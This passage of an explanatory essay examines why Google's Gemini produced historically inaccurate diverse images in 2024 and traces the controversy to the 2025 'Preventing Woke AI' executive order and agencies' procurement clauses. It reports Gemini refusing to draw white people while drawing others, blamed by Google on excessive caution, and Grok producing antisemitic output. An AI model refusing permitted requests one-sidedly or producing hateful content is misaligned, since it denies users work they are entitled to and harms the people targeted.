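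Neither audit of Google's models tested historical prompts. A model that draws a white person almost every time would get the German soldier of 1943 right even if it ignored the date. Someone would have to test both open and historical prompts on the same version of Gemini to find out whether Google has solved the problem of 2024.

Google has released newer image models since the ones in these audits. Willison (2025), a programmer who had early access to Nano Banana Pro, noted in November 2025 that it can use Google Search to verify facts before it draws. This resembles the remedy that worked best on DoFaiR. *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite for Faster AI Images* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the release of a cheaper model around the start of July 2026. No one appears to have published a demographic audit of Nano Banana Pro or the Nano Banana 2 models, so whether the search feature makes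 their historical people more accurate is unknown. Running DoFaiR's 600 cases about race on Nano Banana Pro, with search on and then off, would test this directly.

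## Was it a technical error, a rushed product or a political choice?

An image generator can vary the people in its pictures without getting history badly wrong if its developer makes it adjust for the subject of each picture. Google's Gemini apparently did not do this, and commentators disagreed about why. Some blamed a technical error and others a rushed launch, while many critics on the right thought Google had built its politics into the product.

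### The technical explanation

Reed Albergotti, who broke the story of Pichai's memo for Semafor, argued below the story that the controversy "isn't really about bias." He thought Google had made errors in fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behavior, and he blamed the guardrails on top of the models. In his view, Google had tried to reduce bias and the attempt "went awry." He believed that nobody there had meant to make the Pope a woman or Vikings Black, and that engineers could fix the problem.

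Raghavan's post and the ImageFX test support his view of where the fault lay. The DoFaiR results show that an instruction to diversify images can make them historically inaccurate even if nobody intends it.

The episode could still have involved bias, since a guardrail can misfire for technical reasons while serving an aim that people reasonably dispute. In the memo Albergotti was commenting on, Pichai admitted that Gemini had shown bias.

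### The rushed product

Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's intervention "wasn't exactly elegant." He said a system needs more nuance to show history accurately while also showing that not all CEOs today are white men. He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, which Google's staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available," though he was guessing from outside the company.

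Google's cofounder Sergey Brin, who was better placed to know, attributed the problem mostly to a lack of thorough testing. *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports his remarks at a gathering in San Francisco about a week after the pause, where he said that Google "definitely messed up on the image generation". He also said that Gemini should by then be at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered. He did not describe those cases, and because Gemini was no longer generating images of people, users could check the claim only on its text answers.

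Margaret Mitchell, the former Google ethics researcher who had suggested how the system might work, blamed poor planning. Writing in Time, she called Google's strategy "inexpert" and recalled that many people had accused the company of putting reckless speed first when it fired her. She had a grievance against Google, but her explanation is close to Brin's.

Haste can explain why Google missed the errors, but not why they took this form. An image generator rushed out with no diversity measure would more likely have embarrassed Google by showing executives only as white men. Someone had decided to prevent that, and the political argument is about that decision.

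### The political explanation

Critics on the right cited Gemini's refusals to draw white people and its text answers, neither of which a careless diversity rule easily explains. According to The Federalist's *Disastrous Gemini Rollout Exposes Leftist Rot Permeating All Of Google* (2024), Gemini would not acknowledge the shortcomings of communism but readily criticized capitalism.

A newspaper columnist excerpted in Hot Air's *Google's Problems Are Worse Than I Thought* (2024) had planned to write that Google, afraid of losing ground to ChatGPT, had released an immature product. After users began testing Gemini's text answers, the columnist instead decided that Google seemed to have programmed it to avoid offending the far left of American politics.

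Several former employees interviewed for *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), published in The Free Press, blamed a company culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of excellence. One of them, Shaun Maguire, called Gemini's failures a symptom of a larger cultural change. But he was a partner at Google Ventures, the company's investment arm, from 2016 to 2019 (The Washington Times, 2024). He left more than four years before the launch, so he can speak about Google's culture but not about how Google built Gemini.

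Mind Matters (2024) quotes another of the interviews, in which a former Google Brain researcher called the model "just a series of decisions that humans have made." This is equally true of a chatbot with no political slant. To show that Google's culture caused the errors, the critics would need to identify a decision and the reason for it. Solana's unconfirmed account of a several-page diversity "preamble" comes closest to doing this.

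The critics' better evidence is that Gemini refused to draw a white family but would draw a Black one. Casey Newton of Platformer thought Google's first statement strongly suggested a bug rather than a policy, and Raghavan later blamed excessive caution, but neither account explains this difference. A safety filter might have learned to associate requests for white people with racist material, which would produce this pattern without anyone ordering it. Google has never said whether that happened.

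The text answers are weaker evidence of a deliberate choice. Brin said Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it. He said any text model, including ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok, would produce some answers that felt far left if people tested it deeply enough. Brin was defending his own company and gave no data. However, *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, mentions studies in which popular chatbots sometimes gave left-of-center answers on policy. It adds that the answers often depend on how someone frames the question or which part of the internet the system summarizes. If several companies' models lean the same way, their shared training material is a more likely cause than one company's culture.

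Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Google "timid" and observed that technology companies had long been sensitive to accusations of bias. His account suggests that Google may have overdone its diversity measures because it feared bad publicity, whatever its staff believed. Thompson did not excuse the company, and he called for Pichai to resign after the text answers spread.

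### What Google intended

Much of the disagreement came from treating three questions as one. The easiest to answer is whether Google meant to diversify the people in Gemini's images, because Krawczyk, Raghavan and Hassabis all said it did.

Google denies that it meant to falsify history, and the pictures make the denial believable. An Asian soldier in a Nazi-era uniform does nothing for the representation of Asian people, and it is hard to see why anyone at Google would have wanted one. The episode also led to a selloff of about $90 billion in the stock of Google's parent, Alphabet. Still, Google might have known that its rule would sometimes produce false pictures and accepted the risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Gemini Incident Continues* that we may never know how far Google's actions were "accidental versus intentional," and no internal document published since has settled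 the question.

Google's default was a value judgment. Google chose to show a range of people for a prompt like "a person walking a dog." Even if the reason was practical, as Newton argued, someone had to decide which differences matter and how large the range should be. Leaving the model alone would also have been a choice, in favor of whatever proportions the training pictures contained. A reader can therefore object to the default without believing that anyone set out to rewrite history, or defend it while agreeing that the images of soldiers were indefensible.

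Ars Technica's explanation, overcorrection, fits the soldiers and senators well, because variety itself was the error there. It fits the one-sided refusals less well, because a system that adds variety should still draw some white people. Hidden image prompts can't explain Gemini's answers about Musk or communism, which were text. Google may have overcorrected Gemini's text too, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The explanation also takes Google's aim as given, so it doesn't address whether that aim was good.

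### From Gemini to an executive order

The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* describes how Gemini became the symbol of "woke AI" for American conservatives. At a Paris summit in February 2025, with Pichai sitting nearby, Vice President JD Vance recalled Google's image generator "trying to tell us that George Washington was Black." Soon afterwards, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Google and 14 other technology companies about their past efforts to reduce bias in AI.

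On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity," and acknowledge uncertainty.
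- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI." Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's first example is plainly Gemini, though the order does not name it. Trump wrote that one major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy."

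Trump's wording implies that Google taught the system to put diversity ahead of accuracy. This goes further than Google's account, in which the tuning failed to allow for history. The public evidence does not show that anyone at Google ranked the two this way. The word "trained" is accurate only if Google trained a model for this purpose, as Solana reported.

The pictures would be the same under either description. Google's instructions to the system, particularly any about historical subjects, could help show which is correct, but Google has not released them.

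The order deals more directly with the instruction being hidden, as Ars's headline put it, than with the historical errors. A vendor can satisfy the rule on ideological judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A diversity instruction that users could read might therefore be acceptable for images of "a firefighter," but it would still break the truth-seeking rule if it altered the signers of the Declaration of Independence.

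Yet the order applies only to models that generate "natural-language responses." A language model that rewrote prompts might meet that definition, but Imagen 2, which generated the images, would not.

### Can a model be neutral?

Critics object that no developer can deliver a model free of ideological bias. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argues that bias is inherent in the data and design of every AI system, because a model amplifies the views that appear most often in its training material. She also claims that language models have no mechanism for determining facts. That goes too far, since a model can look facts up, and doing so made historical pictures more accurate in the DoFaiR tests. But looking up facts does not help where people disagree about values.

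They also disagree about which questions are political. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, asked NPR whether an answer about the importance of measles vaccination would now count as politically charged. Other critics saw selective enforcement. xAI's Grok produced antisemitic tirades in the same month as the order. Days later, xAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

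The administration's reasoning partly meets the objection. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, but that as a buyer it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A customer can ask for qualities that a regulator could not fairly impose on everyone. The order also requires officials to allow for technical limitations. Its ban on built-in judgments covers only intentional ones, so a developer could comply with that ban even if its model had biases from the training data. The objection is stronger against the broader requirement that models "shall be neutral," because an agency would need an agreed test of neutrality to enforce it.

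### How agencies have carried out the order

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued its instructions on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the office's director repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI." Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

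In practice, the instructions mostly require paperwork. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo does not bar agencies from buying any particular model. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" to inform their document requests.

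Hickok thinks this leaves too much to the vendors, who evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them. Most of the major developers already had contracts, which agencies must revise only where practicable. She also reported in March 2026 that the administration was expanding its use of Grok despite evidence of political bias, and had not imposed the "pretty harsh" repercussions that a White House official had described to the Senate.

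The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains a stricter contract clause. A model's default answers must not favor any party, ideology or viewpoint. Contractors must test for ideological and demographic bias, including with pairs of matching prompts on different subjects, and the department can withhold payment if they fail to correct a violation. A contractor might therefore have to correct an image generator that drew only white executives, which is the problem Google was originally trying to solve.

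The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, released its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and revised it twice. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first draft with the June version, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the version that took effect on 19 October.

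| Version | What the contractor must do | What it contains about ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows the principles | Bans manipulation in favor of dogmas, with DEI as the example |
| June draft | Ensure that it follows them | Bans manipulation in favor of "ideological dogma," without naming DEI |
| October clause | Make "reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers | Drops the ban on partisan judgments, but lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

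The June draft drew more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition that said companies supplying other developers' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality." The October clause conceded much of this. It calls for "accuracy" instead of the executive order's "historical accuracy," dropping the phrase that most directly recalled Gemini.

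Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah." In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), she says they reflect how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still worried about the tests for ideological content, because people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. The government can suspend a model at any time, and a contractor it dismisses for cause may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order.

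The Pentagon kept the language that the GSA had mostly removed. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a 20 October memo told the department's purchasing officials that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them contract templates. Officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so the requirements may vary even within the department. The OMB instructions behind all these clauses will expire in December 2027 unless its director extends them.
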